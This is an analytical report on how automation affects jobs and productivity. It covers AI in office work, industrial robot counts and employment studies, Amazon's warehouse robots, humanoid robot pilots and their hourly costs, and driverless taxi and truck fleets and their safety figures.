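Official productivity figures do not separate the effect of AI from the effect of cutting surplus staff. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in most of the American economy. These industries use AI heavily, and some economists take this as a sign that AI is already making office workers more productive. But white-collar headcount has been falling, and a firm that produces the same output with 95 workers instead of 100 has raised output per worker by 5.3%. AI may be doing the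 work of the other five, or the firm may have had five more people than it needed since 2021.

Hiring fewer beginners can raise measured productivity even if nobody works faster. Suppose a firm has 80 experienced workers who each produce 10 reports a month and 20 beginners who each produce 5, for a total of 900 reports, or 9 per worker. If it stops replacing beginners and 10 of them leave, the remaining 90 workers produce 850 reports, or about 9.4 each. Output per worker rises by about 5%, although total output falls.

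Official productivity figures usually divide output by hours worked, and the hours of salaried office staff are hard to measure. Wilkins cites an analysis by the workplace software company ActivTrak in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes a day longer than those who did not. This may be because busy people are more likely to use AI. But if AI does lengthen the working day and official statistics miss the extra time, some of the apparent gain in output per hour comes from longer hours.

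Output itself is more informative. If an industry's output grows faster while its workforce shrinks, overstaffing is a less likely explanation, and the case that AI is responsible is stronger if the firms that use it most account for the change. Information, finance, and professional services have long differed from the rest of the economy, and the Yale researchers found that their mix of occupations was already changing unusually fast before ChatGPT. Comparing these industries' growth with their own past growth is therefore more useful than comparing it with construction or restaurants.

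## Robots in factories and warehouses

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, unloading hot castings at a plant in New Jersey. Economists can therefore follow the effects of robots on jobs over decades. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This is usually a jointed arm bolted to the floor, with a gripper, welding gun or paint sprayer at the end.

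The definition of a robot excludes much automation. Cranes, conveyor belts and looms do not count, because they have a single purpose or need an operator. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) point out in *Robots and Jobs* that the definition also excludes automated storage systems and machines that only assemble circuit boards, although these may replace workers as robots do.

### Why robots suit car bodies

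A car body starts as a few hundred pressed steel panels. A conveyor brings each partly built body to a station, where clamps hold the panels in almost exactly the same position every time. Robot arms press welding guns against set points and pass a current through the metal to fuse it. About a minute later the body moves on and the next one arrives. A typical body needs several thousand of these welds.

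A basic robot arm repeats a path that an engineer has stored in advance, without having to recognise anything. If a panel were five centimetres out of place, the robot would weld the wrong spot, so the factory spends heavily on making parts identical and holding them still. A large arm can swing more than 100 kilograms at speed and usually cannot detect a person in its way, so it runs at full speed behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. This preparation is expensive, but a car maker can spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of nearly identical car bodies.

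In the final assembly of cars, people still do most of the work. They reach inside the body to fit wiring, carpets, seals and trim, which bend and don't lie in exactly the same place each time. Tesla tried to automate much of this stage for its Model 3 in 2017 and 2018, then removed some of the machinery because it slowed production.

### Where the robots are

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than double the number seven years before. *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* (Popa, 2026) reports 603,000 installations in 2025, up from 254,000 in 2015, an average increase of 9% a year.

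The 5 million figure is the operational stock, meaning robots in use. It grows by less than the number installed because old robots are retired. The stock was 4.66 million at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). If it then grew by 9% while factories installed 603,000 robots, about 180,000 must have left the stock. The federation estimates retirements by assuming that a robot works for twelve years, rather than counting them, so its stock figure would be too low if factories keep their robots for longer.

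| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots in 2025 and accounted for about 59,000 of the roughly 61,000 increase in annual installations from 2024. Installations in the rest of the world hardly changed, at just under 250,000, because gains in the United States, India and Brazil only made up for declines in Japan and Europe.

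The last column of the table gives robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. The figures come from *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, an article in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas about the federation's November 2026 release. A density of 152 means one robot for every 66 factory workers. South Korea has one for every nine, and the United States one for every 31.

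Robot density depends as much on the count of workers as on the count of robots, and a wrong worker count can badly distort it, as China's figures show. The International Federation of Robotics first put China's density for 2024 at 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, third in the world and well above Germany's. The federation then adopted new official employment data and, in *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, cut the figure to 166, or 22nd place. China had about 2 million robots either way, but the first figure implies some 36 million manufacturing employees and the second some 122 million. The same revision lowered the world average for 2024 from 177 to 132. With the revised figures, older claims that China's factories are more automated than American ones no longer hold on this measure.

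Robots are concentrated in a few industries. Electronics and car makers accounted for 47% of the robots installed worldwide in 2024. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery accounted for 72% of those installed in China in 2025, based on figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In the United States, car makers installed 13,500 of about 38,000 robots, according to preliminary data in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Food producers installed about 3,000, up 30%, which was roughly as many as electronics firms installed.

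Demand outside these core industries can swing sharply. Popa notes that Chinese food and drink companies bought 37% fewer robots in 2025 after buying 86% more the year before, and that installations in textiles fell by 92%. A one-year jump in a new market is therefore weak evidence that robots have become better suited to the work there.

The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would be growth of about 7.5% a year from 2025, slightly slower than over the past decade. The federation represents robot makers, and its president is an executive at one of them, but forecasts of this kind have a decent record. In 2015, when there were at most 1.75 million robots, the Boston Consulting Group forecast a stock of 4 to 6 million in 2025, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo.

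### Job losses in American local labour markets

The best-known estimate of what robots do to jobs comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who compared about 700 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They could not observe how many robots each zone had. They instead calculated its exposure from how many robots each industry added nationally, relative to its workforce, and how many of the zone's workers were in that industry at the start:

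exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

Suppose the car industry added ten robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. A zone with 20% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a zone with 2% would have an exposure of 0.2. If the first zone then lost more jobs than the second, robots would be a possible cause.

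American car makers might have bought robots because they were already losing sales, in which case the jobs would have gone anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in other advanced economies to predict which American industries would adopt them. If German and French car makers also bought robots, the reason was probably better technology more than falling sales in America. But car makers in all these countries could have had the same problems, so the researchers also adjusted for Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs. They also checked that the areas exposed to robots had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

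American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In the 2017 version of the study, a zone with average exposure ended up with an employment rate 0.37 percentage points lower, and wages 0.73% lower, than a zone with none. The drop in employment equals 6.2 local jobs lost per robot. Losses were largest in manufacturing and among people without a college degree, and no occupation or level of education showed an offsetting gain.

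Comparing zones cannot directly give the national job loss, because robots in Michigan also make cars cheaper in Florida, leaving people there with more to spend on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for this with a model of trade between zones, which reduced the estimated loss to 5.6 jobs per robot. Counting only the jobs lost in the industries that used the most robots reduced it to 3. The final version, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), estimates that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

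Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* puts the equivalent at 3.3 workers per robot. If 60% of adults have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to about 1,670 adults, and 0.2% of that number is 3.3.

The national effect was small, a fall of 0.2 points over fourteen years, compared with more than four points in the recession that followed. The effect was much larger in places such as Detroit. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimate may include the effects of other machines and software that factories installed along with their robots.

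### Why studies of other countries found less

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used the same robot data but reached a milder conclusion in *Robots at Work* (2018). They compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Prices fell where robots spread. Low-skilled workers' share of employment fell, but total employment did not fall significantly.

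The results differ partly because the studies compared different things. When a car plant in Ohio replaces welders with robots, the welders spend less in local shops and restaurants, which may then lay off staff. A comparison of commuting zones includes those losses, but a comparison of industries includes only the changes within the car industry. The industry may also sell more cars because robots have made them cheaper, including in countries that adopted fewer robots. It could then keep its workforce while a foreign rival's shrinks.

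The effect of robots on employment also varies by country. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues applied the commuting-zone method to Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), with data from 1994 to 2014, and found no effect on total employment. Factories in exposed areas lost jobs, but business services in the same areas gained about as many. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so adding robots does not inevitably cause losses like the American ones. German manufacturers' exports were growing, and strong works councils may have encouraged them to retrain workers instead of dismissing them.

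German factory workers whose industries adopted robots were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The entire loss of factory jobs came from employers hiring fewer young people. American payroll records show a very similar pattern in office jobs exposed to AI, and the German result makes it somewhat more believable that automation is the cause there too.

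Robots arrived later in China than in the United States, but they spread much faster. In *How do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households through the 2010s. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, employment was about 7.5% lower and hourly earnings about 9% lower, mostly among less educated workers. Those who kept their jobs worked longer hours, and some older workers retired early. These percentages can't be compared directly with the American ones, which measure the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. They do suggest that adding robots can hurt some workers even in a country short of young workers.

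### Firms that buy robots and firms that do not

Firms that buy robots usually end up with more employees. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and estimated that adopters raised output by 20–25% within four years and employment by about 10%, while wages fell as a share of their costs. Such results are probably accurate, but the firms that adopted robots had already been doing better.

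When a firm that adopts robots adds jobs, those jobs may come from its competitors. Suppose three factories have 100 workers each, and one buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110. If the other two lose customers and shrink to 92 each, industry employment falls from 300 to 294, but a study of only the adopters would show a 10% gain. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, found this pattern in France. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these were large firms with a fifth of the sector's employment. They expanded, their competitors contracted, and overall industry employment fell.

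This also helps reconcile the firm studies with the regional ones. The same caution applies to studies of firms that adopt AI. The Danish central bank's result is the opposite of the Spanish and French ones, since small firms that adopted AI hired fewer people. Those firms may have used AI to save on staff without winning new customers, or three years may have been too short for them to grow.

### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

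The International Federation of Robotics classifies most warehouse robots, which are wheeled machines that carry goods, as professional service robots rather than industrial robots. The category also includes cleaning and hospitality machines. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales at almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics in warehouses and elsewhere. The same release counts about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots. These figures cover 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. The sample changes each year, so the federation advises against comparing reports from different years.

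Many American users rent their robots as a service. Unlike a factory with a welding line, a warehouse can therefore try a few without a large purchase, and perhaps add some before Christmas and return them afterwards.

Amazon has the largest known robot fleet. It bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. The fleet was then spread over more than 300 sites, and the company employed about 1.56 million people. Most of the robots are low, wheeled platforms. In an older warehouse, a worker walks along the aisles with a trolley to find each item in an order. In a robotic one, the worker stands at a station while a platform drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and brings it over. The worker takes out the item and puts it in a container, and the next shelves arrive. Robot arms further along sort finished parcels, which are easier to handle because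 each is a closed, labelled box or bag.

This system works for much the same reason as a car body line. The platforms use markers to track their position on a fenced floor, and they lift shelves of a standard shape. The difficult step is picking an item at the station. A bin may hold a paperback, a bottle of shampoo and a soft toy pressed together, and the robot has to find the right one, grip it without crushing it and leave the others in place. People also put most of the new stock into the bins, load awkward lorries and deal with spills, damaged goods and stuck machines.

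Robots have begun to do some of the picking. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about 75% of the kinds of items in its warehouses. If each item in a three-item order has a 75% chance of being suitable, the robot can complete only about 42% of such orders alone (0.75³). Amazon has to keep people nearby for the rest, so labour falls by less than the share of items the robot can handle, unless software can send the difficult items to separate stations.

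During the first decade of these robots, employment in American warehousing grew from about 700,000 in 2012 to about 1.9 million in 2022, because online shopping expanded much faster than robots reduced the labour needed per parcel. In the terms of Bessen's rule, demand outgrew productivity. Employment had fallen slightly by 2025, and Amazon's worldwide workforce has stayed close to 1.6 million since 2021 even though the company sells considerably more. Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of this, so the flat headcount does not show how much of the work robots have taken over.

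Amazon's own plans are more direct evidence. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033. At its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, about a thousand robots had let Amazon employ a quarter fewer people than it would otherwise have needed. Amazon replied that the documents gave one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring plans. The 2027 and 2033 figures are also targets that depend on assumptions about how many people Amazon would otherwise hire, and a team that builds robots has reason to be optimistic about them.

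As with office jobs, layoff figures would miss most of such a reduction, because warehouse workers leave so often that employers can cut jobs by pausing hiring. At a site with 1,000 workers where 80 leave each month, a three-month hiring freeze would shrink the workforce by nearly a quarter.

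## Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots have two arms and a roughly human body and are meant to work in places built for people, whereas Amazon built its warehouses around its robots. Shipments of humanoids are growing very fast, but most of the machines shipped so far do no work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do.

### Shipments and where the robots go

The research firm Omdia counted 13,317 humanoids delivered worldwide in 2025, up from about 2,000 in 2024, according to All About Industries (2026). The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree delivered 5,168 and 4,200 of them, and Tesla delivered 150. The total equalled about 2% of the number of conventional industrial robots that factories installed that year.

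Other firms' counts for 2025 are higher. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000, and the research firm IDC counts about 18,500. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, Counterpoint more than 22,000 and IDC close to 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim of over 40,000 for China alone. Some counts may include unfilled orders, and firms probably disagree about whether a knee-high dancing robot or a two-armed robot on wheels is a humanoid.

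The latest count, again from Counterpoint, is over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026. HumanoidMegaHub reports that AgiBot's share fell from 43% in the first half to 28.8% in the third quarter, which implies AgiBot shipped about 14,300 robots in nine months. Its executives said in the summer that they expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 this year, so makers' forecasts deserve little weight.

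According to IDC estimates reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), about 70% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from 16%, or about 3,000 robots, in the whole of 2025. Even if each of the 7,500 did one full-time job, they would replace about a tenth as many workers as American employers added in an average month this year.

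The breakdown in Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) is similar. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments, and guiding or serving customers for about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Many of AgiBot's smaller robots go to Chinese companies that rent them out for shows. TechNode puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but that category presumably includes robots used for entertainment, such as dancing at shop openings.

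Prices also suggest that few of these machines are built for heavy work. Sellers puts the average revenue per robot at about $29,600, whereas the next version of Digit, a warehouse and factory robot from the American company Agility Robotics, will cost about $200,000. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* that many Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, and that some experts think makers can already build more humanoids than customers want.

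A humanoid robot in a factory may still be in testing. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* cites a McKinsey consultant who put the number of humanoids working in factories at around 200, though that estimate may predate most of this year's shipments. Tesla had planned to have 5,000 of its Optimus robots in its own factories in 2025. But in January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and that the robots were there mainly to learn, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026).

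Musk's latest statements about Optimus, from an earnings call on 21 October, concern production and sales and don't show that the robot now does useful work. Tesla has started building Optimus on a line in Fremont, California. Musk expects slow and "somewhat bumpy" growth in output, and sales to other companies from around the end of 2027.

### Figure's robots at BMW

The American company Figure has published unusually detailed results from a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its Figure 02 robots worked in 2025. The robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them to within five millimetres in a welding fixture. Figure reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over eleven months, and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

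The pilot logged 1,250 hours of robot work over eleven months, about 70% of the roughly 1,800 hours a full-time employee would work in that time. Reports differ on whether one robot or several did the work, and if there were several, each did less. Figure says the robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays.

Figure reports that the robots placed over 99% of parts correctly in each shift. At their average loading rate of 72 parts an hour, that could still mean up to seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. These errors hardly matter if a person can straighten a part in a few seconds, but if each one stops a welding line for five minutes, the plant loses over half an hour of production.

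BMW says it also modified the factory for the robots, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the plant's 5G coverage, as reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

A cycle took 84 seconds, but Figure's results don't include a worker's time for comparison. The plant's current trial, in which a newer Figure robot moves components from containers into trolleys, provides better evidence on speed. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said in August 2026 that the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. His statement is more credible than most about humanoids because it comes from the customer and is unflattering.

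### Digit at Schaeffler and Toyota

Agility's Digit has a longer commercial record. At a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts, Digit carries 25-pound baskets of freshly pressed parts to a conveyor belt. Each trip takes about a minute. The robot works two four-hour shifts and recharges between them. It cannot detect people nearby, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier. Agility's engineers have to map the site and set up each task. The employee who used to carry the baskets became a supervisor.

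Neither company has disclosed how many robots work there. In a stock-market filing, Agility says that Digit moved about 25,000 containers at Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98% "operational accuracy". If the walk back also takes a minute, making each trip two minutes, a robot would make 240 trips in an eight-hour day, and about five would go wrong. The 25,000 trips would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one person's shifts. Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoids by 2030.

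Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm is another customer, under an agreement that Robotics Press' *Agility Robotics* dates to February 2026. Agility's published total of 65,000 operating hours covers all nine customer sites, so it doesn't show how fast or reliable Digit is at Toyota. The total equals about 36 years of full-time work by one person, or about twelve full-time workers over the nearly three years that Agility says Digit has been in commercial use.

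Agility's revenue is also small. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites the same filing, which shows revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. At the rental price planned for the next Digit, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year. Agility also reports more than $300 million in orders from a single customer, to be filled over several years, and plans to deploy around 800 robots in 2027.

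### Chinese factories

Robot makers in China report faster and more reliable work. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight AgiBot robots worked day and night on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, loading, unloading and moving parts. AgiBot says the robots positioned parts to within a millimetre and never confused good products with faulty ones, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Six full days of work by eight robots is about 1,150 robot-hours, nearly as many as Figure logged at BMW in eleven months.

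Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, a robot made by PIABOT Robotics that cuts screw threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part, and the robot takes as little as 12.9. The robot's figure is its best time and the worker's is the usual one, but even at equal speed, a robot that can work through the night would produce far more. At 12.9 seconds each, it would finish about 5,600 parts in 20 hours, while a worker finishes 1,600 in eight.

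In another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, PIABOT says the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. With that many tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, or one in 760. That would be about one-fifteenth of Digit's 2%, but the tasks are different and the G2's result covers a single day.

*Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that the battery maker CATL also claims human speed and 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which robots usually handle badly.

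Results are somewhat weaker with fabric, which slips and stretches. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing robots, reports that its machines separate pieces of cloth successfully 97% of the time, and that over 98% of the resulting sewing meets the standard. At these rates, about 95 of every 100 attempts end in an acceptable product. The figures cover only one type of garment and one fabric. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots handle individual steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people.

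A trial of a few days also provides little evidence about wear. Wang Zhongyuan, who runs a research institute in Beijing, bought ten humanoids for his team. Five broke down within two months, and he had to buy fans to cool the robots' arms. Laboratories probably treat robots more roughly than production lines do, and newer models may last longer, but a factory that must keep a spare for every working robot has to buy twice as many.

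### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility says that Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler plant pays $20. On these figures, the robot costs about the same as a person only if it works as fast. Rivière and Denain found in February that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. In an hour-long demonstration, for example, a Figure robot sorted parcels at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. At that speed, Digit would need four hours to do an hour of a person's work, which would cost $40 to $100.

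The employer's side of the comparison is also too low, because payroll taxes and insurance might bring the cost of a $20 wage to about $26. The bigger uncertainty is how many hours the robot works. Agility plans to rent out the next Digit for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or $107,000 a year if the fee is spread over five years. A buyer would pay about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which comes to $80,000 a year. Dividing these sums by the hours worked gives the cost of replacing one hour of a person's work:

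| Hours the robot works in a year | Rented, human speed | Rented, half speed | Bought, human speed | Bought, half speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 (one shift) | $54 | $107 | $40 | $80 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $27 | $54 | $20 | $40 |
| 7,000 (20 hours a day, 350 days) | $15 | $31 | $11 | $23 |

At these prices, a robot that works a single shift, as Digit does at Schaeffler, costs far more than a person. A purchased robot would have to run for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year to reach Agility's lowest figure, $10 an hour. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, but this saves money only in a plant that has work for it at night.

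The table leaves out the cost of supervision. If one employee paid $20 an hour looks after four robots, that adds $5 to each robot-hour, or $10 to each hour of human work replaced if the robots work at half human speed. But hardware prices could fall a great deal. If a robot as capable as Digit cost $30,000 and its other costs stayed the same, it would cost $46,000 a year to own, or $23 an hour on a single shift at human speed.

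Simpler machines, as well as people, can be alternatives to humanoids. Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center says that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. Carrying baskets along a fixed route from a press to a conveyor seems to be one of these jobs. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Rivière and Denain found that a human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work, although a humanoid would have an advantage if it could switch between several jobs during a shift.

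### Progress with new places and new workstations

Such switching requires robots to handle unfamiliar objects and places, which Rivière and Denain called the main bottleneck. Most of the demonstrations they assessed used robots trained for one task in one setting. In September 2026 Figure published a test of this ability. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had learned the three tasks elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new.

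Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, and the judging was blind, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news report. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a robot got no partial credit for putting away only some of the 13 to 15 toys, and that a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety even once.

Figure also tested a version of the model with the same design and training on the three tasks, but without earlier training on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. This version succeeded in only 9% of trials. Such a large gain from recordings of people is important because robots have far less training data than language models. Figure ran the test itself, but the comparison is well designed to isolate the effect of Index.

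A simple calculation shows how much the robots improved at each step. Suppose a robot must put away 13 toys and has the same chance of success with each. To finish the whole task 9% of the time, it must succeed with about 83% of toys, and to finish 56% of the time, about 96%. That improvement cuts the failure rate per toy to about a quarter of its earlier level. Finishing 99% of the time would require success with about 99.9% of toys, which means cutting the failure rate by a further factor of nearly 60. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a robot that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds, but a robot that can be left alone may still be some way off.

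Factories need less of this flexibility than homes do, because they can keep parts and lighting the same. Setup time may matter more for them. AgiBot reports that its first workstation at Longcheer took about four months to go live, and that copies took one to two weeks. If the same team sets up ten stations one after another, the average is about three weeks each.

This saving applies to copies of a station whose problems the engineers have already solved. A manufacturer with ten different tasks might need closer to the four months for each one, unless skills transfer between tasks. Lou says adapting to unfamiliar materials and objects is a key problem the industry has yet to solve. AgiBot's executives say sales are limited mainly by a shortage of commercially worthwhile uses, rather than by the capacity to build robots.

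## Driverless taxis and trucks

Self-driving cars crossed a desert in 2005, but the public could not pay for a driverless ride until 2020. As of late 2026, driverless taxis carry a noticeable share of passengers in a few American and Chinese cities and almost none elsewhere, and driverless trucks are further behind.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| March 2004 | No vehicle finishes a 142-mile desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency; the best covers about seven miles |
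| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a similar race |
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish a DARPA race through a mock town with other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| October 2023 | A car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise drags a pedestrian in San Francisco; California suspends Cruise's permit, and GM later closes the service |
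| 2024 | Waymo opens to the public in San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| Spring 2025 | Aurora starts hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston |
| January 2026 | Tesla offers the public rides in Austin without a safety monitor |

Waymo took nearly four years to expand its public service from one city to two, based on the launch dates in Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. In September 2026, it launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa together, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

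### Fleets and rides

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to use part of a $5 billion loan to expand to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim goal is 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

The best data on rides come from California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The weekly rate was 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak, in April.

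The national total is less certain. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimates 4 million rides a month by scaling up from 1.4 million in the San Francisco area, where Waymo has about 1,200 cars. But the regulator recorded roughly 1.4 million for all of California, where Waymo has at least 2,100 cars. Scaling September's California rides from 2,100 cars to Herger's national count of 3,800 gives about 2.8 million a month, or 650,000 a week. The true number is probably a little lower, since cars in newly opened cities are likely to be less busy. Even at 650,000 a week, Waymo would be well short of the million it expected to pass by the end of 2026, according to a Quartz report from early in the year.

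Musk planned for Tesla to have 500 driverless taxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but in early June 2026 about 20 were running without a monitor (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). Growth has been faster since. Kothari cites a partly crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, though some may still carry a monitor (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In Houston, Tesla had only 34 cars in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

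Tesla has not said whether its 10 million miles include supervised driving. Its unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to just over a million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by 2 December, the fleet would have had to drive about six times as many miles per week, so the total probably includes supervised miles.

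In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had reached the same level in April 2025, up from 10,000 in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had just under 1,000 cars in late 2025 and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

These fleets are tiny compared with the number of people who drive for a living. When California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in October 2025, the law covered more than 800,000 people, or nearly 400 for each Waymo in the state. That ratio understates the fleet's size because most drivers work part time. Uber paid about 8.8 million drivers worldwide $20.8 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, or about $2,400 each. Comparing rides is fairer. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for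 40 hours a week, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California equal the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers.

### Trucks

A loaded truck needs much more distance to stop than a car does, and a crash at full speed is far more dangerous, although freight once looked like the easier market because motorways have no pedestrians or cyclists. TuSimple ran a truck with no one on board in Arizona in December 2021 and later left the American market. Waymo stopped developing trucks in 2023 to focus on taxis.

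Aurora began its driverless truck service between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the observer did not drive. Federal rules require a driver to set out warning triangles behind a stopped truck, so Aurora needed a waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

By January 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles, about what one long-haul driver covers in two and a half years at roughly 100,000 miles a year. Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Even if each truck did the work of two drivers because it needs no sleep, 200 trucks would replace about 400 of roughly 2 million drivers. Kodiak, another American company, started in an easier setting, hauling sand on private oilfield roads in West Texas.

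### Crashes per million miles

Most of the safety evidence concerns Waymo, which produced most of it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
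| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

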